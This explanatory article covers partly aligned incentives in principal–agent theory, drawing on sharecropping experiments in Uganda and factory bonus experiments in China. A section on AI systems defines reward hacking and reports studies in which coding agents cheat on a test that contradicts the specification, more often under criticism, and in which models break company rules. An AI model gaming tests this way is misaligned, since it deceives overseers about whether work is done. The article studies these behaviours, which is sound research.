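# Partly aligned incentives: how the coverage and strength of a reward shape the behaviour of human and AI agents

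## What partial alignment and incentive strength mean

Economists call a person or organisation that delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. Examples include a client and a lawyer, a patient and a doctor, and shareholders and a chief executive. More recently, researchers have applied the same terms to people and AI systems. The principal cares about the result but usually cannot watch all of the work, so the common remedy is to base the agent's reward on something observable. Economists call this observable quantity a performance measure, while machine learning researchers usually call it a proxy.

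For example, the owner of a furniture shop (the principal) might hire a salesperson (the agent) and pay a wage plus 10% of the profit on each sale. The commission is the reward, and the profit recorded at the till is the performance measure. The owner wants that profit, but also wants customers to buy a sofa that fits the room and to come back in five years, neither of which the till records.

Partial alignment means that the agent's reward rises with some of what the principal wants, but not with all of it or not in full. Coverage is the set of the principal's goals that the reward responds to, and share is the fraction of the outcome that the agent keeps while bearing the cost of producing it. A sales commission in a furniture shop can fall short on both. Its coverage is incomplete because a salesperson who talks a customer into the wrong sofa collects the whole commission, while the shop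 loses the customer. The share is incomplete if, for example, an hour of overtime would bring in another 100 of profit and the salesperson would receive only 10 of it. If an evening hour at home is worth 20 to them, they go home, although staying would have left them and the shop 80 better off in total.

Raising a salesperson's commission from 10% to 50% increases their share of each sale but doesn't change what the commission covers. The salesperson now stays an extra hour to make a sale, but also earns five times as much for selling a customer the wrong sofa.

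The lost customer in the example is a side effect, meaning a change that pursuing the reward causes in something the reward does not cover. Distortion is the underlying mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that raise the principal's benefit. A salesperson who records sales to friends who return the goods a week later is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. An agent's own preferences are what the agent would choose without a reward. For example, a salesperson may enjoy giving honest advice and do it without being paid for it. These preferences can make up for a badly designed reward, at least while the reward is weak.

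Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a real case with the same structure. The US bank Wells Fargo rewarded its branch managers strongly for selling extra products to existing customers, and measured their performance daily. As the bank tightened the targets, some managers opened accounts in customers' names without the customers' knowledge. The empty accounts brought in about $2.6 million. Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees resigned or lost their jobs. Holmström considers the damage to the bank's reputation much greater than these losses.

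### Where the ideas come from

The best-known name for the coverage problem comes from the management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". His examples included universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. Holmström thinks Kerr's warning would have helped Wells Fargo, but finds little in the article about what to do instead. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the related observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

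Economists came to the subject through the sharing of risk. In Holmström's account, Robert Wilson (1969) and Stephen Ross (1973) asked when a principal and an agent who share risk optimally will also agree about which gambles to take. James Mirrlees, in work from 1975, was the first to treat in general the problem of getting an agent to work hard when the principal sees only a noisy result. He found that, under common assumptions, the principal can get very close to the ideal outcome by paying a flat wage and imposing a severe penalty for results so bad that a diligent agent would almost never produce them. This was awkward, because real contracts look nothing like that. Holmström's 1979 paper showed that, when there is one kind of effort, an extra signal is worth using in a contract exactly when it adds information about what the agent did.

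In 1987, Holmström and Paul Milgrom proposed the simple pay rule that most of the later literature uses, a fixed wage plus a constant amount per unit of result. They argued that this rule discourages gaming. A salesperson who gets a lump-sum bonus for reaching a monthly target, and who is far below it on the 28th, does best to push the remaining sales into next month. Under a constant commission, the next sale earns the same amount whatever the running total, so the salesperson gains nothing by delaying it.

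### The one-task model

Take an agent with one task, and measure effort *e* in units such that one unit of effort produces one unit of output. The principal pays

w + b·e,

where w is a fixed wage and b is what the agent receives for each extra unit. Effort costs the agent e²/2. The cost grows faster than the effort does, as it would for someone whose tenth hour of work is harder than the first, and at effort e one further small unit costs e.

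The agent chooses e to make w + b·e − e²/2 as large as possible. Another unit brings b and costs e, so it pays to go on while e is below b and to stop when they meet:

e = b.

Effort equals the reward per unit. The fixed wage determines whether the agent takes the job and how the two parties divide the gains, but it does not affect how hard the agent works.

Pay only transfers money between the two parties, so their joint surplus is output minus the cost of effort, e − e²/2. This is largest at e = 1, which requires b = 1, a full share. With b = 1/2, the agent supplies half as much effort, and the surplus is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Half a share thus loses only a quarter of the surplus, because the units of effort the agent doesn't supply are the most costly ones and would have added the least surplus.

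If b = 1, the agent keeps all the output, so the principal can earn only through a negative w, which means the agent pays a fee to get the job. *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the two economists' shared prize, calls this a franchise contract. It is the ideal arrangement for an agent who has enough money and doesn't fear risk. Most people work for a wage instead, and the classic explanation is that they dislike risk.

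### Noise, and the best strength under risk

Now let the principal see only x = e + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². In the shop this might be the weather, or a new housing estate down the road. Pay is w + b·x, and its variance is b²σ². The agent would accept a somewhat lower average in return for certainty, and a number r measures how much lower. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, assume a form of risk aversion under which the risky job is worth the same to the agent as a sure payment of

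w + b·e − e²/2 − ½·r·b²σ².

The last term is the cost of bearing risk. It does not contain e, so the agent still chooses e = b. For a given b, noise does not change effort in this model, but it makes that b more expensive for the principal, because the agent will work elsewhere unless compensated for the risk.

The principal is neutral about risk, so the joint surplus is now e − e²/2 − ½·r·b²σ². Putting in e = b gives b − b²/2 − ½·r·σ²·b². A slightly higher b adds 1 − b − r·σ²·b to this, and the best b is where the addition reaches zero:

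b* = 1/(1 + rσ²).

Holmström's version has one more factor, for how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. With a cost of e²/2 that factor is 1.

As an example, let r = 2 and σ² = 0.5. Then rσ² = 1 and b* = 1/2.

| Reward per unit (b) | Effort | Output minus effort cost | Cost of risk | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
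| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A full share gets the most work out of the agent, but the whole gain is spent on paying them to bear the risk. If a better measure cut the variance to a quarter, b* would rise to 0.8. b* approaches 1 as either r or σ² goes to zero, making the contract a franchise, and approaches 0 as either grows without limit, making the agent an ordinary salaried employee.

If the trade-off between risk and incentives holds, riskier jobs should come with weaker incentives, but data from real workplaces mostly do not show this. Only four of the 26 empirical studies that Canice Prendergast reviewed found it, according to Chowdhury and Karakostas (2019) in *An experimental investigation of the ‘tenuous trade-off’ between risk and incentives*. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast interprets the data as showing stronger incentives where there is more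 uncertainty, which he explains by delegation. An employer who knows what should be done can give orders, check that people follow them and pay a flat wage. In an unpredictable business, the employer does not know what to order, so the employee decides and is paid for results. Selection also makes the data harder to interpret, according to the Academy's paper, because people who mind risk less may choose riskier work, and they need less compensation for a strong incentive.

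Laboratory experiments can hold other factors fixed, and the trade-off between risk and incentives does appear in them. Chowdhury and Karakostas divided 360 students into employers and employees. An employer offered a fixed wage and a piece rate, and an employee who accepted then chose an effort level e from 5 to 10, at a cost of e². Given the students' measured risk aversion, the best piece rate was 20 without noise and about 13.4 with it. Employers did offer lower piece rates and higher fixed wages when there was noise. Corgnet and Hernan-Gonzalez (2019), in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, found the same shift when agents worked on a real task instead of choosing an effort level. However, their agents produced substantially more under noise, which the model does not explain. So the mechanism looks real, but other factors often seem to outweigh it in actual workplaces.

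Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees of fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, which amounts to a commission of at least 90%, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive. The restaurants are otherwise very similar, so risk aversion r and measurement noise σ² seem unlikely to differ enough to move the incentive strength b from nearly 1 to 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to managers having several tasks that compete for their attention, which a model with one task cannot represent.

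### A reward has no strength by itself

If effort were no burden to the agent, its payoff would be w + b·e, and it would exert as much effort as physically possible for any positive b, whether 0.01 or 100. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant would therefore not change the agent's behaviour.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the choice of an agent that simply picks whatever scores highest. If three routes score 3, 5 and 4, the second is best, and it is still best at 300, 500 and 400. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) states the general result for optimal control, which is that scaling all reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the optimal policy (the rule for choosing actions).

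The size of a reward matters only when something holds the agent back. If the effort cost is c·e²/2 instead of e²/2, the agent chooses e = b/c. Multiplying both b and c by the same number, as happens when dollars are restated as cents, leaves effort unchanged, but doubling b alone doubles effort. Incentive strength is therefore the ratio of the reward for one more unit of the measure to whatever holds the agent back.

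Machine learning has a close parallel in Boltzmann-rational agents, which favour better options but don't always choose them. Such an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(reward/λ), where the temperature λ sets how random the choice is. If two options have rewards 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by three raises this to 95%, and cutting λ to a third has the same effect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave the behaviour of these agents exactly the same, and rescaling is not one of them.

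### What plays the part of strength in AI systems

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats an AI system with a badly or incompletely specified objective as an instance of the principal–agent problem. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2019) with the more specific idea that the reward used to align a model is a kind of incomplete contract. Coverage applies to AI easily, but strength needs more care, because an AI system gives up no leisure when it works and so b has no effort cost to offset. At least three other things can take the place of effort cost, and they are not interchangeable.

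The strength of an AI system's incentive depends partly on the amount of optimisation, meaning how long training goes on or how many candidate answers the system produces before keeping the one with the highest score. A system that is optimised only a little stays close to its original behaviour, however large the numbers in its reward. More optimisation moves it further towards whatever the measure favours. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, summarise earlier work as finding that reward hacking increases with more optimisation against an imperfect proxy. Past some point, the principal's true benefit may start to fall while the score still rises, which is called overoptimisation. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for paying long-lived personal AI agents, acknowledges the same risk in its own design. If the principal's values are wrongly specified,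 a more responsive agent will "optimize the wrong thing more effectively".

Another is the weight of a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, which developers often add when they train language models. This weight takes the place of c. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that multiplying the reward and the penalty weight by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, just as doubling b and c does in the one-task model. But if a developer instead fixes the total amount of departure and lets the penalty weight adjust, the scale of the reward again makes no difference, as *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. Similarly, a bigger commission cannot change how long a salesperson works if they must work exactly eight hours. It can only change what they do with the time, if some activities earn commission and others don't.

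The last candidate, stakes stated in the instructions, such as a promised bonus or a threat of shutdown, looks the most like human pay, but the parallel with b mostly fails. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) gave people and language models business dilemmas in which a company rule obstructed a company goal, and asked whether to follow the rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior. People broke the rule 10.9% of the time when they had nothing personal to gain, and 20.1% of the time when breaking it would also earn them a bonus or a promotion. With the same personal incentive, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss, all OpenAI models from 2025, broke the rule between 0.6% and 4.0% of the time. Even models that broke rules freely without the incentive did so less often with it. The rewards were imaginary for people too, so the lack of a real payment can't explain the difference. Kawarada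 and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to avoid self-serving choices. If so, the difference would come from the models' own preferences.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar result when it tested messages that pushed AI agents towards a particular audit judgment. Some of the messages included an inducement, such as a hint about the agent's career. The inducement did not make the agents yield more in any of twelve settings. Compared with neutral filler of the same length, it made them yield slightly less and raised their rate of escalating the matter by 41 percentage points.

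The evidence on threats and criticism is less consistent. Ozer and Nti gave five models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The preregistered effect of pressure was not significant after correction for multiple testing. In a later analysis of the three models that cheated at all, telling an agent that it had failed repeatedly and been criticised for it raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%. Threatening to shut the agent down, nominally a far larger stake, left the rate at 67%.

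## Tenant farmers paid a share of the harvest

In sharecropping, a farmer pays rent for land with a fraction of the crop, most often half, instead of a fixed sum. The landlord is the principal, the tenant is the agent and the harvest is the performance measure. Coverage is nearly complete, because a large harvest is most of what a landlord wants from a field. The incentive falls short mainly because the tenant keeps only part of the crop. Sharecropping is also common. *Moral Hazard* (Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2007 survey of rural Bangladesh in which sharecropping covered 26% of the cultivable land and ordinary renting covered 9%.

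Adam Smith criticised sharecropping for weakening the farmer's incentive to work. John Stuart Mill and Alfred Marshall agreed, and according to *The Role of Risk in Contract Choice* (Allen and Lueck, 1999), nobody challenged this view until 1950. Marshall argued in 1890 that a tenant who hands over half of the return on all labour and money put into the land will skip any work that returns less than "twice enough to reward him". Suppose a day of weeding takes effort worth 10 to the farmer and adds 15 to the harvest. A farmer who owned the land would do the weeding and gain 5, but a sharecropper would receive only 7.50 for it and so would leave the weeds alone.

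### The share model

If the tenant keeps a share s of the harvest, the one-task model applies with b = s and no fixed wage. With an effort cost of e²/2, the tenant chooses e = s, and total surplus is largest at s = 1.

The landlord's income is the rest of the harvest, (1 − s)·e. Since e = s, this equals

s(1 − s),

which is zero at s = 0, because the tenant does no work, and zero again at s = 1, because the tenant keeps everything. It peaks halfway between, at s = 1/2.

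| Tenant's share | Output | Landlord's income | Tenant's income minus effort cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The conflict at s = 1/2 arises because the landlord collects no fixed rent. If the tenant kept the whole harvest and paid a fixed rent of 0.3, the landlord would earn 0.3 instead of 0.25 and the tenant 0.2 instead of 0.125. The rent itself, like a fixed wage, doesn't affect effort. Fixed rent is therefore the benchmark in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, which discusses why anyone uses anything else.

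If a landlord cannot charge rent, the model predicts that raising the tenant's share from 50% to 75% will increase output by 50% and reduce the landlord's income by 25%.

### An experiment in Uganda

Testing this on existing farms is difficult because landlords and tenants choose their contracts. Better farmers may get better terms, for instance, or terms may vary with the quality of the land. Burchardi and colleagues describe a 1971 study of India in which farms worked by their owners produced more than sharecropped farms, but the relationship reversed after adjusting for farm size. A later reform in West Bengal raised tenants' legal share, and output grew, but the reform also made tenants harder to evict.

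Burchardi and colleagues therefore ran what they believe to be the first field experiment on tenancy contracts. They worked with BRAC, a development organisation that runs clubs for young women in rural Uganda. BRAC rented plots of about half an acre near the clubs, leased them to members who wanted to farm, and provided seeds and training. The 304 tenants came from 237 villages and were 21 years old on average. In early 2014, they signed contracts for one season that gave them 50% of the harvest, with no fixed payment in either direction.

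After the tenants had signed, BRAC staff phoned them. Depending on a random draw by village, the staff either confirmed the contract or told the tenant that she had won better terms in a lottery. One group would now keep 75% of the harvest. Another would still keep 50% but would also receive cash at harvest time. Half of the cash group would receive a fixed amount, equal to 25% of the median harvest from a pilot season. The other half would receive either 20% or 30% of that median, with equal probability.

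All the farmers started on the same contract, which kept the groups comparable. If BRAC had advertised a 75% share in some villages, keener farmers might have come forward there. The changes also all improved the farmers' terms, so nobody had a new reason to quit.

The experiment needed the cash groups because a higher share changes more than the incentive. A tenant on 75% earns more from each extra kilo, but she also expects to be richer, and her income varies more with the weather. Expecting more money might make her work less, borrow more easily or take more chances. The group given safe cash shows the effect of extra income without a stronger incentive, and comparing it with the group given risky cash shows whether uncertainty about income matters. The cash groups also test for gratitude, because if tenants on 75% worked harder only to repay a kindness, the tenants who got cash should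 have worked harder too.

A tenant who owes half of her crop has more to gain from hiding some of it than one who owes a quarter, so Burchardi and colleagues sent agriculture students to measure the crops shortly before they ripened. The students marked out squares of 1.5 by 1.5 metres, estimated what every plant inside would yield, and valued the crop at local market prices. BRAC used the same estimates to work out what each tenant owed. The differences between the groups were much smaller when tenants reported their own output.

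### What the tenants did with a larger share

The table gives the average value of the harvest per plot over two seasons, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

| Group | Share of harvest | Cash at harvest | Value of harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract | 50% | None | $95 |
| Higher share | 75% | None | $151 |
| Safe cash | 50% | 25% of a median harvest | $113 |
| Risky cash | 50% | 20% or 30% of a median harvest | $88 |

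A 75% share raised output by about 60%. Together, the cash groups produced only $5 more than the tenants on the original contract. That difference is not statistically significant, and it is significantly smaller than the effect of the higher share, so most of the increase looks like a response to the incentive. The evidence is weaker when the higher share is compared with the safe cash alone. The estimated effect of the safe cash is a third of the higher share's, but the sample is too small to rule out that the two effects are equal.

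Tenants who kept 75% of the harvest spent about 120% more on fertiliser, but this was only roughly $2 instead of $1. They also owned 29% more in farm tools by value, and used eight more days of unpaid help from family and friends than the usual twelve or thirteen. Their own reported working hours hardly changed. So "effort" in the share model has to include everything a tenant puts into a field, and much of it here was equipment and other people's time.

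They also took more risks with their crops. Maize, peanuts and tomatoes depend heavily on rain in this region, while beans are fairly safe. Tenants on 75% produced significantly more peanuts and somewhat more tomatoes, but the value of their beans did not change significantly. Peanuts alone account for $33 of the extra $56. The harvests of tenants on 75% also responded more than twice as strongly to the weather as those of tenants on the original contract. Burchardi and colleagues estimate that extra inputs and extra risk-taking each explain about half of the rise in output, though this split depends on figures taken from other sources for how productive inputs and risky crops are.

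A share of the harvest does not cover the condition of the soil, and a tenant whose contract ends after one season has little reason to look after it. At the end of the second season, Burchardi and colleagues tested the soil for nitrogen, potassium, phosphorus, organic matter and acidity, and found no significant differences between the groups. They also checked whether tenants had neglected other work to concentrate on the plot, but household income was, if anything, higher among tenants who kept 75% of the harvest. However, two seasons are a short time to exhaust a field, especially with so little fertiliser, and they do not rule out slower or unmeasured damage.

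The experiment had other limits too. Its tenants were young women with more schooling than the average Ugandan tenant farmer, and the more educated tenants responded more strongly. Taken at face value, this suggests the effect would be roughly 40% smaller for a farmer with average schooling. Formal sharecropping is less common in Uganda than in parts of Asia, so the tenants may have understood the contracts less well, or farming conditions may differ in ways that affect the results. The experiment also could not measure effects on other people, such as a fall in crop prices if many farmers produced more.

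The higher share raised output by 69% in the first season and by 27% in the second. The second season normally has less rain, and the researchers' weather model predicts a difference of about this size. But BRAC also told tenants about their new terms three months late that season, which may have weakened the response. Many tenants also dropped out of the data, so the analysis covers the plots of 228 of the original 304 tenants in the first season and 192 in the second. Dropout from the harvest survey was similar across the groups, and the effect on output holds even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing tenants. The effects on fertiliser and tools are less certain.

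### How well the model fits

The share model predicted 50% more output and a 25% loss for the landlord. The experiment produced 60% more output and a 20% loss. These results are close to the prediction, but they support the model less than they seem to.

The landlord's loss follows arithmetically from the rise in output, so it is not a second success for the model. If output rises by 60% and the landlord's share drops from a half to a quarter, the landlord receives 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 of the old harvest instead of 0.5, which is 20% less. That leaves only the rise in output to test, and the measurement is imprecise. The standard error is a third of the estimate, so the data are compatible with anything from about 20% to nearly 100% more output. The 50% prediction also assumes that effort costs e²/2, which economists choose because it makes the algebra easy. If the cost rose more steeply, the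 predicted response would be smaller. The model also leaves out the choice of crops, which seems to explain about half of the effect.

The evidence is stronger for a conflict between total surplus and the landlord's income. Output had to double for the landlord to break even, and it did not. Tenants' gross income from the plot rose by 140%, while the landlord lost about $10 per plot. In Todesco, *Field Experiment Finds a Simple Change that Could Boost Agricultural Productivity*, Selim Gulesci, one of the researchers, concludes that policy-makers would have to sponsor such a change and perhaps compensate landlords.

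In principle, tenants could pay that compensation themselves. Burchardi and colleagues calculate that, at plausible levels of risk aversion, a tenant on the original contract would have needed a guaranteed $45 to $55 to be as well off as one with a 75% share. Combining a 75% share with a fixed rent a little above $10 would therefore probably have left both sides better off. Before the experiment, BRAC had asked club members about fixed rents and found that most would not want one. They had little access to credit and worried about a bad harvest.

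### Why people still share harvests

*Incentives and Risk Sharing in Sharecropping* (Stiglitz, 1974), the best-known reply to Marshall, is based on that worry. A tenant who loses the crop still owes the full amount under a fixed rent, but under a half share the landlord absorbs half of the loss. Sharing weakens the incentive, as Marshall held, but it also insures the tenant, and a poor farmer may have no other insurance. This is the same trade-off between risk and incentives as in the one-task model, where the best share can also be a half.

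A 50% share can be the best compromise between incentives and insurance for both parties together, or the most profitable choice for a landlord who cannot collect rent. Raising the tenant's share would make the two worse off in total in the first case, but in the second it would help the tenant more than it hurts the landlord. The welfare estimates from Uganda suggest that the second case applies there.

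The Ugandan tenants seem to have disliked risk. Those with the risky cash had less variable harvests than those with the safe cash, as one would expect if people already facing one risk avoid another, although the groups were small. A larger share of the harvest exposed tenants to more risk but also let them keep more of the gain from a risky crop. The gain apparently mattered more, since the larger share did not make them cautious.

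Sharecropping has other possible explanations. The landlord may contribute something that is hard to specify in a contract, such as advice or upkeep, so both parties need a stake in the result. Or the tenant may have too little money to promise a fixed rent.

### A share as protection against unknown options

All of these explanations assume the landlord knows roughly what the tenant can do, which is often not the case. BRAC supplied seeds for maize, beans and usually peanuts during the experiment, yet a few tenants who kept 75% of the harvest grew tomatoes, which nobody on the original contract did. Another tenant might know a cheaper way to farm, or a way to look busy while producing little.

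*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) examines which contract is best for a principal who knows only some of the agent's options and judges each contract by the worst that could happen. Both sides are indifferent to risk, and the agent's payment can't be negative, which rules out a fixed rent.

Suppose the landlord knows one way to farm the field, which yields y on average and costs the tenant c. The guarantee from a share s then follows in three steps.

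1. The known method is worth s·y − c to the tenant. If the tenant chooses something else, it must be worth at least as much.
2. Costs cannot be negative, so the tenant's share of the harvest, before costs, must also be at least s·y − c.
3. For every unit the tenant receives, the landlord receives (1 − s)/s. At a share of one third, for example, the landlord gets two units for each of the tenant's.

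Whatever the tenant does, the landlord therefore gets on average at least

(1 − s)/s × (s·y − c) = (1 − s)(y − c/s).

This expands to y + c − (s·y + c/s). The part in brackets is smallest when s = √(c/y), so that share gives the largest guarantee, which is (√y − √c)².

With y = 100 and c = 25, the best share is √0.25 = 1/2 and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25.

| Tenant's share | Landlord's income if the tenant uses the known method | Guaranteed income |
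|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a share of one half, the known method leaves the tenant with 50 − 25 = 25. The worst case for the landlord is a method that costs the tenant nothing and yields just over 50. The tenant prefers it because half of that yield is slightly more than 25, and the landlord receives about 25 instead of 50. At a share of 0.25, the known method only just covers the tenant's costs, so the tenant may as well do nothing, and the landlord has no guarantee.

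A bonus can do worse than a half share. Suppose the landlord pays the tenant 50 for any harvest of at least 80 and nothing for a smaller one. The known method again leaves the tenant with 25. The tenant can also plant a risky crop that takes no effort, yields 80 slightly more than half the time, and otherwise fails. The expected bonus from this crop is slightly above 25, so the tenant chooses it. The landlord keeps 30 when the crop succeeds and nothing when it fails, or about 15 on average. Under a half share, the risky crop would bring the tenant only about 20, so the tenant would stay with the known method.

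Carroll proves that no other contract has a better guarantee than the best simple share. However, Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that a principal can do strictly better by drawing at random from a set of simple shares, provided that the principal trusts randomising to help against this kind of uncertainty. Different shares have different worst cases, so no single set of hidden options is as damaging against a random draw.

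The guarantee holds only if the harvest is everything the landlord values. Step 3 ties the landlord's gain to the tenant's, which works only for things they divide. Suppose the tenant can get 110 from the field, at the same cost of 25, by exhausting the soil. The tenant's payoff rises from 25 to 30, so the tenant does it. The landlord's half rises from 50 to 55, but if the land loses 40 in value, the landlord ends up with 15, below the guaranteed minimum of 25. If it loses 60, the landlord ends up with −5. The contract doesn't limit this damage, because the tenant bears none of it. Carroll also warns against using the model where an agent could gain a great deal privately, for instance by stealing the output.

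### Shares divided among many

Sharing a reward among several people also weakens the incentive to work. Suppose N farmers work a field together and divide the harvest equally, and each unit of effort still adds one unit to the harvest. Each farmer receives 1/N of what their own effort adds, so each chooses e = 1/N. With ten farmers, for example, each supplies a tenth of the ideal effort. The total harvest is N × 1/N = 1 whatever the size of the group, so in this model ten farmers sharing a field produce no more than one farmer who keeps everything. The group achieves 75% of the possible surplus with two members, 19% with ten and about 2% with a hundred. Similarly, an executive who owns 1% of a company's shares receives, through those shares, only 1% of the value their effort adds.

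Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, traces the problem to the requirement that the members divide exactly what they produce. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, writes this as s₁(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x, where x is the joint output and each sᵢ(x) is one member's pay. If output rises by one unit, total pay can rise by only one unit. But for every member to work as hard as they should, each one's pay would have to rise by a full unit, or n units in total. Unequal shares don't help, since a larger share for one farmer means a smaller one for another.

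Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who does not work in the field and who takes in or pays out any difference between the harvest and the farmers' pay. For two farmers, the ideal effort is 1 each, giving a harvest of 2. The outsider pays each farmer 1 if the harvest reaches 2, and keeps everything if it falls short. A farmer who expects the other to work then gains 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 by working and nothing by slacking. Without the outsider, the farmers would not carry out the threat, because after a poor harvest they would rather divide it than throw it away. Holmstrom suggests that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships.

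The arrangement is fragile, though. If each farmer expects the other to do nothing, doing nothing is also the best reply, since reaching 2 alone would take effort worth 2 and earn only 1. Bad weather can push the harvest below the target even when everyone has worked. In a large group, such random variation easily hides one person's slacking. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the principal sees only the joint output. They report that US employment data are consistent with this.

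## Factory workers paid for quantity and not for quality

The owner of a clock factory wants both a large number of clocks and clocks that work, whereas a landlord mostly wants a large harvest. Counting clocks is much cheaper than testing them. If the factory pays by the number of clocks, workers may work harder, or they may hurry and take less care. Taking less care to go faster is an example of effort substitution, which means moving effort from unrewarded tasks to rewarded ones because they compete for the same time or resources.

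Effort substitution is hard to study because researchers usually have no data on quality unless the employer measures it. But when the employer does, workers have a reason to keep quality up even if their pay doesn't depend on it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided this problem by measuring quality in secret.

### An experiment in five Chinese factories

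Between 2009 and 2012, Hong and colleagues ran nine sessions at five firms in Fujian province that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The 126 workers did simple jobs on their own, such as packaging wall clocks or wedging components into clock modules. Their employers counted each worker's output, but checked at most 5% of the products for quality and didn't record who had made them, so workers risked little by being careless.

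The researchers hired inspectors to check everything the workers made, either in a separate room or while the workers were off duty, and to record the defects in each worker's output for every hour. The workers did not know about the inspections or the experiment.

A session usually took three days. On the first day, everyone worked as normal. On the second, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for that day, while the others received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The groups swapped on the third day. Workers earned the bonus for each unit they made above an hourly target. In one session at a clock factory, workers had been making about 600 units an hour, and the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each unit above 700. Bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

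The thank-you letter on its own raised output by about 9%, so the thank-you day is a fairer comparison for the bonus day than an ordinary working day. The table compares the bonus day with the thank-you day, using 2,272 hourly observations from all three days. The first two columns of results are regression estimates and the last two are simple averages.

| Workers | Change in output | Change in defect rate | Average defect rate, thank-you day | Average defect rate, bonus day |
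|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 126 | +16.2% | +72.4% | 1.23% | 1.63% |
| 64 on an hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| 62 on a piece rate | +3.7% | Not significant | 0.123% | 0.125% |

An earlier draft (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) gives 25.6% for output and 61.3% for defects, because it compares the bonus day with the ordinary working day.

The bonus made workers faster and less careful, and most of the change came from the three firms that paid by the hour. The thank-you letter also made hourly workers 21% faster, without a significant rise in defects in the regressions. Hong and colleagues infer from this that the production process does not force faster workers to make more mistakes, so the extra defects on the bonus day reflect a choice to take less care. However, the bonus sped these workers up much more than the letter did, and mistakes may become hard to avoid at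 that pace.

### How much quality the factories lost

The estimates of 72.4% and 97.0% probably exaggerate the loss of quality. The simple average defect rate rose by only about a third, both overall and among hourly workers. The estimates come from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. Workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 0.0000001 to every rate. On the resulting scale, an increase from no defects to a rate of 1% counts as 11.5, while an increase from 1% to 2% counts as 0.7. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how many hours were free of defects.

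Hong and colleagues report that their results are robust to the size of the number they added. Still, the same method gives a 48.5% rise in defects for piece-rate workers, whose average defect rate barely changed. The direction of the effect seems better established than its size, though the difference between the simple averages for all workers narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

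The factories still gained output after subtracting the defects. Suppose an hourly worker makes 100 products without the bonus and 129 in the same time with it. If each product can have only one defect, defects rise from about 2.4 to 4.1, so the factory gets 17 extra products per extra defect. But packing an alarm took about five steps, and with five possible defects per product, the factory gets only three or four extra products per extra defect. The experiment did not measure what a faulty alarm costs the company, so it does not show whether the extra output was worth the extra defects. The bonus also raised the labour cost of each unit by roughly a fifth, because pay rose by about 40% and output by only 16%.

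The estimate for piece-rate workers is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable rise in defects. The 2015 draft concludes that the trade-off between quantity and quality exists only for workers on an hourly wage. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), more accurately states that the effect is statistically significant only for those workers.

The bonus also gave piece-rate workers less reason to hurry than it gave hourly workers. They reached the target in 31% of the hours on the bonus day, compared with 87% for hourly workers. Their output rose so little that one would expect few extra defects. The two groups also worked in different factories on different products. Before the experiment, hourly workers made 68 units an hour with a defect rate of 1.9%, and piece-rate workers made 568 with a defect rate of 0.13%. The researchers chose minor jobs that needed little training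 and argue that workers are unlikely to have picked them for the form of pay, but the jobs themselves may still explain part of the difference.

### A model with two tasks

The theory behind the experiment comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom, whose leading example is paying teachers by test scores. In their model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, written (e₁, …, eₙ). Two tasks are enough here, so e₁ is effort on quantity and e₂ is effort on quality.

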